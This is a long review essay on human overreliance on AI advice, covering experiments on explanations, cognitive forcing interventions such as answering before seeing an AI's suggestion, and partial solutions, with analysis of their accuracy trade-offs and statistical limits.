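### Faster decisions, but no less overreliance

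An explanation can save time without making people more careful. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a version of the game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The explanations did not reduce the errors it caused and sometimes increased them. Yet people finished sooner and were often more accurate, and they found the task no more or less demanding.

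When the AI is usually right, people can become more accurate overall without becoming less likely to accept its wrong answers. In *HoT* (2025), for example, 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw answers in which the AI had highlighted the facts it took from the question, while others saw the same answers without highlights. Students who saw highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. They recognised 84% of right answers, compared with 79%, but caught only 55% of wrong ones, compared with 72%.

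Highlights made people 5.7 percentage points more accurate at judging the AI's right answers and 17.4 points less accurate at judging its wrong ones. At those rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people accept 45% of its wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. A highlighted fact can match the question while the calculation that uses it is wrong.

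### Newer tests of what makes reasoning checkable

Language models often show their reasoning step by step, which gives people something to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025) tested whether the layout of this reasoning makes it easier to check. They showed 125 students solutions to school maths problems as plain text, highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram. Students who saw plain text correctly judged 73.5% of solutions. The other formats raised this to between 80.6% and 85.6%. No format was significantly faster than plain text.

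However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the faulty step is a better measure. Students with plain text found it 66% of the time, compared with 79% to 85% for the other groups. Since their task was to look for errors, the result shows that layout can help people who are already checking, but not that more people would choose to check.

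In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of organising a model's reasoning, with 50 participants. When the reasoning was plain text in a simple sequence of steps, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly saw errors in 7.7% of sound solutions. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each format received at most 50 judgements, and every participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have spotted some errors by comparing versions. These limits weaken any ranking of the six formats more than they weaken the finding that people's favourite format need not be the easiest to check.

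Changing the layout may matter less than adding information. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged AI answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the reasoning had no clear effect.

The researchers then used AI models as judges to test ways of rewriting the reasoning. Simpler or more structured wording did not consistently help the judges. On factual questions, they did better when a stronger model had checked each claim and the rewritten text flagged the doubtful ones. This method requires something other than the user to find the error first, as did the maze path that turned blue after crossing a wall.

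## A meal-planning experiment with three forcing interventions

An explanation can help people catch an error only if they read it. Cognitive forcing interventions change the steps a person takes before accepting an AI's answer and explanation, without changing the answer or explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such interventions in an experiment where 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals.

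### Forcing in medicine

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the medical educator Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to interrupt their own reasoning where it tends to fail. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede ranked such methods by how much force they apply, from prompts that merely encourage a better choice to removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can use one by mistake.

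Checklists and diagnostic time-outs fall somewhere in between. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a 2026 medical review, recommends a time-out when a patient treated for asthma doesn't improve as expected. Before adding another drug, the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma at all.

The benefits in medicine have been modest. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies and estimated that these tools can make diagnoses slightly more accurate. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, found that teaching the strategies to medical students did not help. Buçinca and colleagues class such training as education and use "forcing" only for steps taken during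 the decision, which they expected to work better.

Steps of that kind can fail too. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to trigger biases. After each case, half of them had to complete an on-screen checklist that asked, for example, whether they were sure and what the worst-case scenario was. They solved 2.8 cases on average and the others solved 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In separate interviews, people who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt that it made them more accurate. The trial excluded about three quarters of its 300 volunteers because they gave too few usable answers, so it could have missed a small benefit.

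### The meals and the simulated AI

Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

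The first choice needed only a look at the plate and some everyday knowledge of food, since every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest. The best replacement came from a formula. The researchers measured the flavour similarity of two ingredients as

*flavour molecules found in both ÷ flavour molecules found in either*.

They took the ten most similar ingredients and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, which favours replacements that do reasonably well on both. A replacement with 90% less carbohydrate but only 10% similarity has a harmonic mean of 18%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. Nobody could work this out from a photograph, so the first choice is the better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

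The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the second-highest source, which contained little carbohydrate. With a burger, for instance, it might miss the bun and suggest replacing the tomato. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a participant who compared the list with the photograph had a good chance of spotting the error.

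### Five ways to present the same advice

Two of the designs used ordinary explanations. Both immediately showed the recognised ingredients and the AI's top four replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. One also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was low.

The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but delayed them:

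- **On request:** the participant saw the AI's suggestion only after clicking a button.
- **Own answer first:** the participant made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change them. This is a judgment-first procedure.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for, or one that contradicted an answer they had already given. They expected people to use the wait to form their own guess, and then to check the explanation against it.

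The interventions also change how much extra time or effort it takes to think. People who have to answer first have already made the effort to solve the problem when they see the AI's answer. People who have to wait 30 seconds can study the plate during the wait without losing any more time. The button instead makes seeing the AI's answer take slightly more effort.

A sixth design had no AI and served as the baseline. Each participant worked through 13 meals with one design and 13 with another, and the first meal in each set was practice. Three of the 12 scored meals in a set came with a wrong suggestion. The participants were US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes.

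### When the AI was wrong

The published averages for the first choice, the ingredient to remove, are as follows:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

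Nearly half of the unaided participants found the right ingredient in these meals. Only 8% of participants did when they saw a wrong suggestion with an ordinary explanation. The forcing interventions raised this to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. Both improvements were statistically significant, as was the remaining gap between forcing and the unaided baseline.

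When the AI was wrong, people given ordinary explanations cut the carbohydrates in their meals by an average of 3%, compared with 11% for people in the forcing designs and 24% for people with no AI.

The reduction in overreliance is less clear for the whole decision. The share of participants who followed the AI's top suggestion on both choices was 30% with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing, and the difference was not significant. More people got both choices right with forcing, but still only 9%, compared with 3% with ordinary explanations and 18% for people working alone. In all three groups, roughly a third of those who found the right ingredient also picked the best replacement. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people notice what the AI had missed, but did not make them better at choosing a replacement.

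These results fit the account in which people accept AI answers out of habit. The error was visible on the plate, many people could have avoided it on their own, and a short interruption was enough to help some of them. But the participants also had little reason to check. Apart from the flat fee, the only reward was a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. Spread over 260 recruits with 26 meals each, the bonuses come to about 0.13 cents per meal, or half a second's pay at the researchers' target of $10 an hour. Someone who checked only when the money justified the effort would have copied the AI too. The experiment did not vary the reward, so it can't distinguish between the two accounts.

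In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman suggests using forcing effects as a benchmark for other research. The effect of making people stop and think estimates how much attention alone can achieve, and a more elaborate explanation or display should beat it. In this experiment, the benchmark would be 19 percentage points. An explanation that did no better than that might have worked because it interrupted people.

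The same reasoning applies to experiments in which people study an explanation to predict the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had found that such tasks can give different results from real decisions. The 2021 paper suggests that this is because a prediction task makes people attend to the AI, and so is itself a strong forcing intervention. If so, an explanation that does well in a prediction task may do worse when people are making a decision and can ignore the explanation.

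### When the AI was right

Over all meals, forcing and ordinary explanations did equally well. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The paper gives no separate figure for those meals, but one can estimate it from the one-in-four share of errors:

*accuracy when the AI is right ≈ (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) ÷ 0.75*.

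For ordinary explanations this gives (56 − 2) ÷ 0.75, or about 72%. For forcing it gives (57 − 6.75) ÷ 0.75, or about 67%. Taken at face value, these results mean forcing increased underreliance by about five percentage points. They are approximations, because the published figures are rounded averages from a statistical model, and the margins of error are wide enough that forcing may not have increased underreliance at all.

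The estimates also show that people were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. With ordinary explanations, they accepted about 72% of the AI's right ingredients and 64% of its wrong ones. Forcing lowered these figures to about 67% and 48%, widening the gap from 8 points to 19. This improved appropriate reliance, but people still did far worse than if they had copied every suggestion, which would have identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

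On these numbers, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. It would then be worthwhile only if a mistake on a meal the AI got wrong did more than about five times as much harm as a mistake on any other meal. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which is doubtful.

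The figures support using forcing selectively. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective interventions for the small share of decisions in which they are likely to change the result, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and who is using it. A follow-up from Buçinca's group, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), used recorded interactions to train a system that chooses what kind of support to give. People who worked with the versions optimised for accuracy made more accurate decisions. Getting people to learn about the subject was harder and worked only in some cases.

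### How much of a burden was it?

The paper's abstract describes a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Other writers put this more strongly. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, says participants disliked the interventions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) goes further, describing the most effective ones as often "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome".

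The average ratings are milder than that. After each set of meals, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

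People rated the forcing designs as about a third of a point more complex than ordinary explanations, but the average for forcing was still just below the middle of the scale. This was the only statistically significant difference. People found the task no more difficult with forcing. On average, they leaned towards wanting to use the forcing designs frequently, only slightly less than the ordinary ones. The questionnaire had no question about frustration.

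Even the complexity rating is hard to interpret. The version without AI had the simplest screen, with a photograph and two menus, yet people rated it the most complex. They may have been rating how hard it was to find an answer. If so, the higher complexity score for forcing partly reflects the time they spent without the AI's help.

The evidence for the trade-off is instead the correlations between ratings and performance. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse, while those who found the task difficult were better at finding the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted the negative correlation they observed between how acceptable people found a design and how well they did when the AI was wrong.

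However, the correlation could arise without any difference between designs. Suppose one participant trusts computers and copies whatever the AI suggests, while another is suspicious and examines every plate. The first will find the task easy, like the system and miss the AI's errors. The second will work harder, like the system less and catch more errors. A group of such people would produce the same correlation even if they all used one design. The study would show that effective designs are unpopular only if the designs themselves received different ratings, and their ratings for preference and trust did not clearly differ.

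Participants may still have disliked the interventions, since small differences in preference and trust both pointed that way and the study may have been too small to confirm them. The questionnaire also did not measure the burden of the added time. The 30-second wait alone adds six and a half minutes over 13 meals, whereas the whole study took about 15 minutes for 26. A paid volunteer may tolerate that delay more readily than someone who faces it at work every day.

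### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. An intervention can help everyone a little and still widen a gap if most of the benefit goes to people who were already doing well. They divided the participants at the median score on a four-question test of Need for Cognition and analysed each half separately. An asterisk marks a significant difference between forcing and ordinary explanations:

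| | High scorers, ordinary | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
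| Would use frequently (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Difficulty (1–5) | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefited people with high Need for Cognition. The second and third rows support this, since only the high scorers improved significantly there. But in the first row the two halves gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Forcing also cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient by about a quarter in each half, although the drop among low scorers was not significant.

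Showing that the groups differ requires comparing their gains directly; a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other is not enough. For finding the right ingredient, a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a difference in gains between 12 points in favour of low scorers and 20 points in favour of high scorers. For getting both choices right, where the case for unequal benefit looks strongest, the range is from about two points in favour of low scorers to 14 in favour of high scorers. The data are therefore compatible with unequal benefit but don't demonstrate it.

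More surprisingly, high scorers accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients than low scorers did with both kinds of design, although people who enjoy thinking might be expected to be harder to mislead. Low scorers were no better at spotting the errors, but they more often chose an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the AI's (38% against 16% with ordinary explanations). Some of them may have been answering carelessly, which would lower their measured overreliance even if they didn't check the AI's answers.

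High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. The paper reports that high scorers found forcing more complex as well, but the two averages it prints for them, 2.64 and 2.95, look like a copying error. They are identical to the averages for the whole sample and do not fit the average of 2.65 that the text gives for high scorers across both kinds of design.

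Based on these ratings, Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter interventions might suit people with low Need for Cognition, who would benefit more and still accept them. This is a guess, since the experiment did not vary how strict an intervention was for a given person. Other studies have not settled whether the trait matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes mixed findings and notes that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems or recommendations that were always correct.

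### Limits of the comparison

The exclusion rule may have exaggerated the gap between people with and without AI. The researchers excluded 49 recruits who, in more than 55% of their answers, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but a careless person who copied the AI would always choose something on the plate and would stay in the sample. So the rule removes careless people more reliably from the unaided group, which could make that group look better relative to the groups with AI.

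The paper also leaves out three further designs that it calls exploratory. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticises the field in general for experiments that are too small, unshared data and a lack of preregistration, and advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent teams have repeated a finding. The main result, the rise from 8% to 27%, is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it comes from one low-stakes task with one kind of error. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a later test with psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations.

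The experiment gives little basis for choosing among the three interventions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among them on any measure, but the 663 decisions with a wrong suggestion were spread over five designs, or roughly 130 for each. Judging by the published standard errors, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points between two interventions.

The result for people who answered first is still puzzling. They made their first choices under the same conditions as people with no AI, so about half should have started with the right ingredient in the meals that the AI got wrong. If they ended near the 27% average for forcing, close to half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up after seeing the AI's. The researchers had hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) later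 found in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* that choosing first improved people's decisions but taught them nothing about the subject, which suggests that many of them did not read the explanation closely even when they chose first.

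## Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One of the three interventions in the meal-planning experiment had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the experiment was too small to separate its effect from those of the other two. Other researchers have directly compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, using exam questions, risk predictions, X-rays and written medical cases.

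### How it could help and how it could hurt

The usual argument for answering first is that it prevents anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgement towards the first information they see. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A radiologist who writes down a rating before seeing the suggestion has at least one judgement that the AI could not have influenced.

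Answering first can also show people which of the AI's answers to check. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of questions and a person on 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They then disagree on 28% of the questions, and those include all of the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in 36% of the disagreements, compared with 10% of all questions, so a person who rechecks only the disagreements can find every error with about a quarter of the checking. The advantage shrinks when people and the AI make the same mistakes, as they often did on the hardest biographies, because their agreement then reassures people about a wrong answer.

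But a person's own first answer can become an anchor too. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice,

*(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*.

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 46% has given the advice a weight of 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average weight in earlier research is about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice. The weight varies, and general practitioners in one study gave AI advice on cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

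The other drawback is that answering first takes extra work. People who must solve a large maze before seeing the AI's highlighted path lose the time the path would have saved them. They lose less time when checking an answer takes as long as finding one, or when they would have worked through the problem anyway.

### Exam questions with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is the largest chatbot study to compare answering first with using the AI from the start. In it, 650 people in the United States answered questions from a set of 396 multiple-choice questions taken from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Each person answered 12 questions on one subject, three alone and nine with a chatbot. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to answer each of the nine alone before they could open the chat. The others could use the chatbot from the start. The chatbot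 was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and participants did not know which. They earned $5.00 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

These are the shares of correct final answers. The last column shows how each model did when the researchers gave it the full question:

| Subject | Chatbot | Person alone | Chatbot from the start | Answer first, then chatbot | Chatbot alone |
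|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41% | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 79% | 78% | 72% |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 81% | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| High school maths | Llama | 45% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| College maths | Llama | 40% | 46% | 48% | 41% |
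| Physics | Llama | 46% | 67% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79% | 72% | 74% | 49% |

Having a chatbot affected accuracy far more than when people could use it. With GPT-4o, average accuracy over the five subjects was 75.4% whether or not people answered first. With Llama, it was 69.8% for people who answered first and 66.6% for those who did not. Chang and colleagues do not report a direct test of the effect of answering first. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives an overall advantage of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −2 to 5.5. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

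Single rows are weak evidence. In college maths, people assigned to GPT-4o scored 28% alone and people assigned to Llama scored 40%. That gap is probably due to chance, yet it is twice as large as any gap between the two orders.

The chatbot helped people who answered first more than it hurt them. After using it, they corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. Most corrections seem to have come from adopting the chatbot's answer. In a pilot with 60 people, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of the 66 cases where someone went from wrong to right.

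The published results don't separately report how often participants accepted right and wrong advice in each order. That would be hard to measure, because each participant had a different conversation and received different advice. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly in all 50 trials when it had the full text. When participants got one of these questions wrong, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations. Participants had often typed an incomplete or ambiguous version of the question. Most of these mistakes were therefore not underreliance, and a first attempt would not necessarily have prevented them.

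The design may also have narrowed the gap between the two orders. Before answering each question, both groups had to read it and rate how confident they were that they knew how to approach it. Chang and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting of the question, so participants had to at least retype it to give it to the AI. People who paste questions into a chatbot at work may think about them less than the group with immediate access did, so requiring them to answer first might have a larger effect.

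### Predicting defaults and rearrests

Two earlier studies tested the same procedure with predictive models that gave only a score or a flag. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases whose outcomes were known, and most participants were shown an estimate from a statistical risk tool.

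Participants gave a probability, and earned more the closer it was to what happened. The score for each prediction was

*1 − (prediction − outcome)²*,

where the outcome is 1 if the person defaulted or broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for a borrower who repays scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
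| Tool's estimate from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, before seeing the estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own prediction first, after seeing the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both tasks when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's estimate. The advantage over seeing the estimate from the start was small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.041 and 0.019), although these were two of several comparisons.

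The third row suggests why it helped. Before they saw the tool's estimate, people who predicted first were already almost as accurate as other people were while looking at it. Roughly 70% of the improvement over having no tool came before the estimate appeared. People had no help with the current case at that point, so they must have learned from earlier ones, and Green and Chen conclude that the tool was training them. Answering first may therefore have helped less by making people check each estimate than by letting them practice predicting and compare their answers with the tool's.

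The predictions were probabilities, so the study has no figure for how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. Green and Chen tested whether people moved further towards the tool's estimate when it was more accurate. When people predicted first, they did not do this in either task. Comparing the tool's estimates with their own predictions 40 times also didn't teach them how good the tool was, since those who had seen it do better tended to rate it as less accurate.

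Predicting first did reduce one bias. People who saw the tool's estimate from the start rated Black defendants' risk 2.3 percentage points higher, relative to white defendants', than the tool did. For people who predicted first, the difference was 0.6 points.

### Veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's readings along with the image. The other eight made their own diagnoses first, then clicked a button to see the AI's readings and could revise their answers.

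Experts often disagree about X-rays, so the researchers separately analysed the findings on which they expected the least disagreement. Each finding is a yes-or-no question, so accuracy converts directly into agreement with the AI:

| | AI's reading from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |

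Answering first reduced overreliance by four percentage points and increased underreliance by two. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, and the standard error for the first is about as large as the difference. Over all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%. These scores overstate how well the radiologists and the AI did, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

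Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, including about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not, they wanted a colleague's second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on sunk costs and on the discomfort of reversing a decision, including evidence that people regret a reversal more even when it improves the outcome.

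Answering first took no measurable extra time. Radiologists who did so averaged 191 seconds per image, compared with 189 for those who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first may have added little work because radiologists have to examine the image in either order. But it made the AI seem less helpful, with radiologists calling it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also rated its help with speed lower, at 2.5 instead of 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

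### Physicians and other clinicians

In a newer trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a version of the language model GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group of 27 physicians consulted the AI first. The other 43 worked through each case with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers.

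Physicians who answered first raised their average score from 75% to 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance (95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for treatment, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the physician first, a difference that could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the physician-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

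The trial also exposed a problem that older risk tools did not have. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the physician, although they had instructed it to disregard the physician's answers. If the AI repeats a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees no disagreement that would prompt a check. A system could avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives the person's answer.

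Some clinicians are more willing to change their first answers than the veterinary radiologists were. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw an AI's diagnosis. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and the clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of them. The AI was right in 379 of those cases and wrong in 16. In another 33, the clinicians rejected its diagnosis and were right. Where they initially disagreed with the AI, they therefore accepted at least 84% of its right diagnoses and at most a third of its wrong ones. They distinguished right from wrong diagnoses well, but these results include no group that saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, so they can't show that answering first was the reason.

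A revised answer doesn't prove that the person looked at the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave.

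### When answering first pays

As with forcing in the meal experiment, the effect of answering first on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *w* the reduction in how often people accept its wrong answers, and *r* the reduction in how often they accept its right ones. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up right, and everyone who rejects a right one ends up wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

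*p·w − (1 − p)·r*,

and answering first improves it only when

***p > r ÷ (r + w)***.

Suppose answering first cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 30% (*w* = 20 points) and acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85% (*r* = 5 points). The break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ (20 + 5) = 20%. Answering first would raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and lower it by 3.75 points if the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

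When there are more than two options, people who reject a wrong answer may still not find the right one. If only half of them do, *w* counts for half as much, and the break-even error rate rises to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

The veterinary study also gives 33%, since *w* was 4 points and *r* was 2. The AI there was wrong on about 6% of all findings. If that rate also held for the clear-cut ones, answering first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. *ChatBench* found weak evidence of the same pattern. With the weaker chatbot, Llama, answering first did slightly better in all five subjects, but the gap could easily be chance. With the stronger one, it made no difference on average.

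The value of additional rejections depends on whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A procedure that produced more overrides in the same proportion would lose about two right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

Time raises the threshold further. Suppose answering first adds two minutes, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour, and a wrong final answer costs $10. The procedure must then improve accuracy by five percentage points to pay for itself. With the same acceptance rates on a yes-or-no question, this requires

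*0.20p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0.05*,

or an AI that is wrong more than 40% of the time. If a wrong answer costs $100, half a point is enough, and the threshold falls to 22%. For a radiologist who would read the image just as carefully in either order, the added time is close to zero and the threshold stays near 20%.

This calculation treats each answer separately, so it leaves out what people learn for later cases. Most of the benefit in Green and Chen's experiment seems to have come from that learning. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites a study of maths education in which a language model's explanations helped students' test results most when they had first tried the problems alone. The paper describes the best time to give people access to a language model as an open question for critical thinking.

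## Forcing interventions in puzzles, writing and psychiatric risk assessment

The meal-planning task suited forcing unusually well because the AI's mistakes were visible in the photograph. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions like this one. Later experiments tested forcing on route-finding puzzles, long written drafts and decisions about psychiatric emergencies, with mixed results.

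### Showing part of the solution

One way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that they have to reconstruct it (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines. In the other, 210 people corrected text.

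People who saw part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked even better.

A partial solution gives people a reason to think but leaves them with less to check. The complete solution did best, which suggests that the missing information hurt people more than the extra thinking helped them. If the main problem were that people accept answers without thinking, the partial solution should have done best.

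A partial solution can still leave a lot of work. Suppose a route passes four junctions with three ways onward at each, which makes 81 possible routes. If an AI states only the length of the shortest one, someone who wants to know which route it means may have to measure dozens. If the AI also shows its choices at the first two junctions, nine routes remain. If it shows the whole route, the person can add up its lengths and compare the total with any other route that looks shorter. This comparison doesn't prove that the AI's route is the shortest, but finding one shorter route is enough to reject it.

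The experiments don't rule out a benefit from withholding information. Withholding it may have made people think harder, but helped them less than the missing information would have. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the complete solution but having one group work on the withheld part first.

The result also depends on people being able to inspect the complete solution easily. In the biography experiment, readers who saw all of the highlighted words still couldn't tell whether the AI was right about the hardest cases, so hiding half of those words would have removed little useful information.

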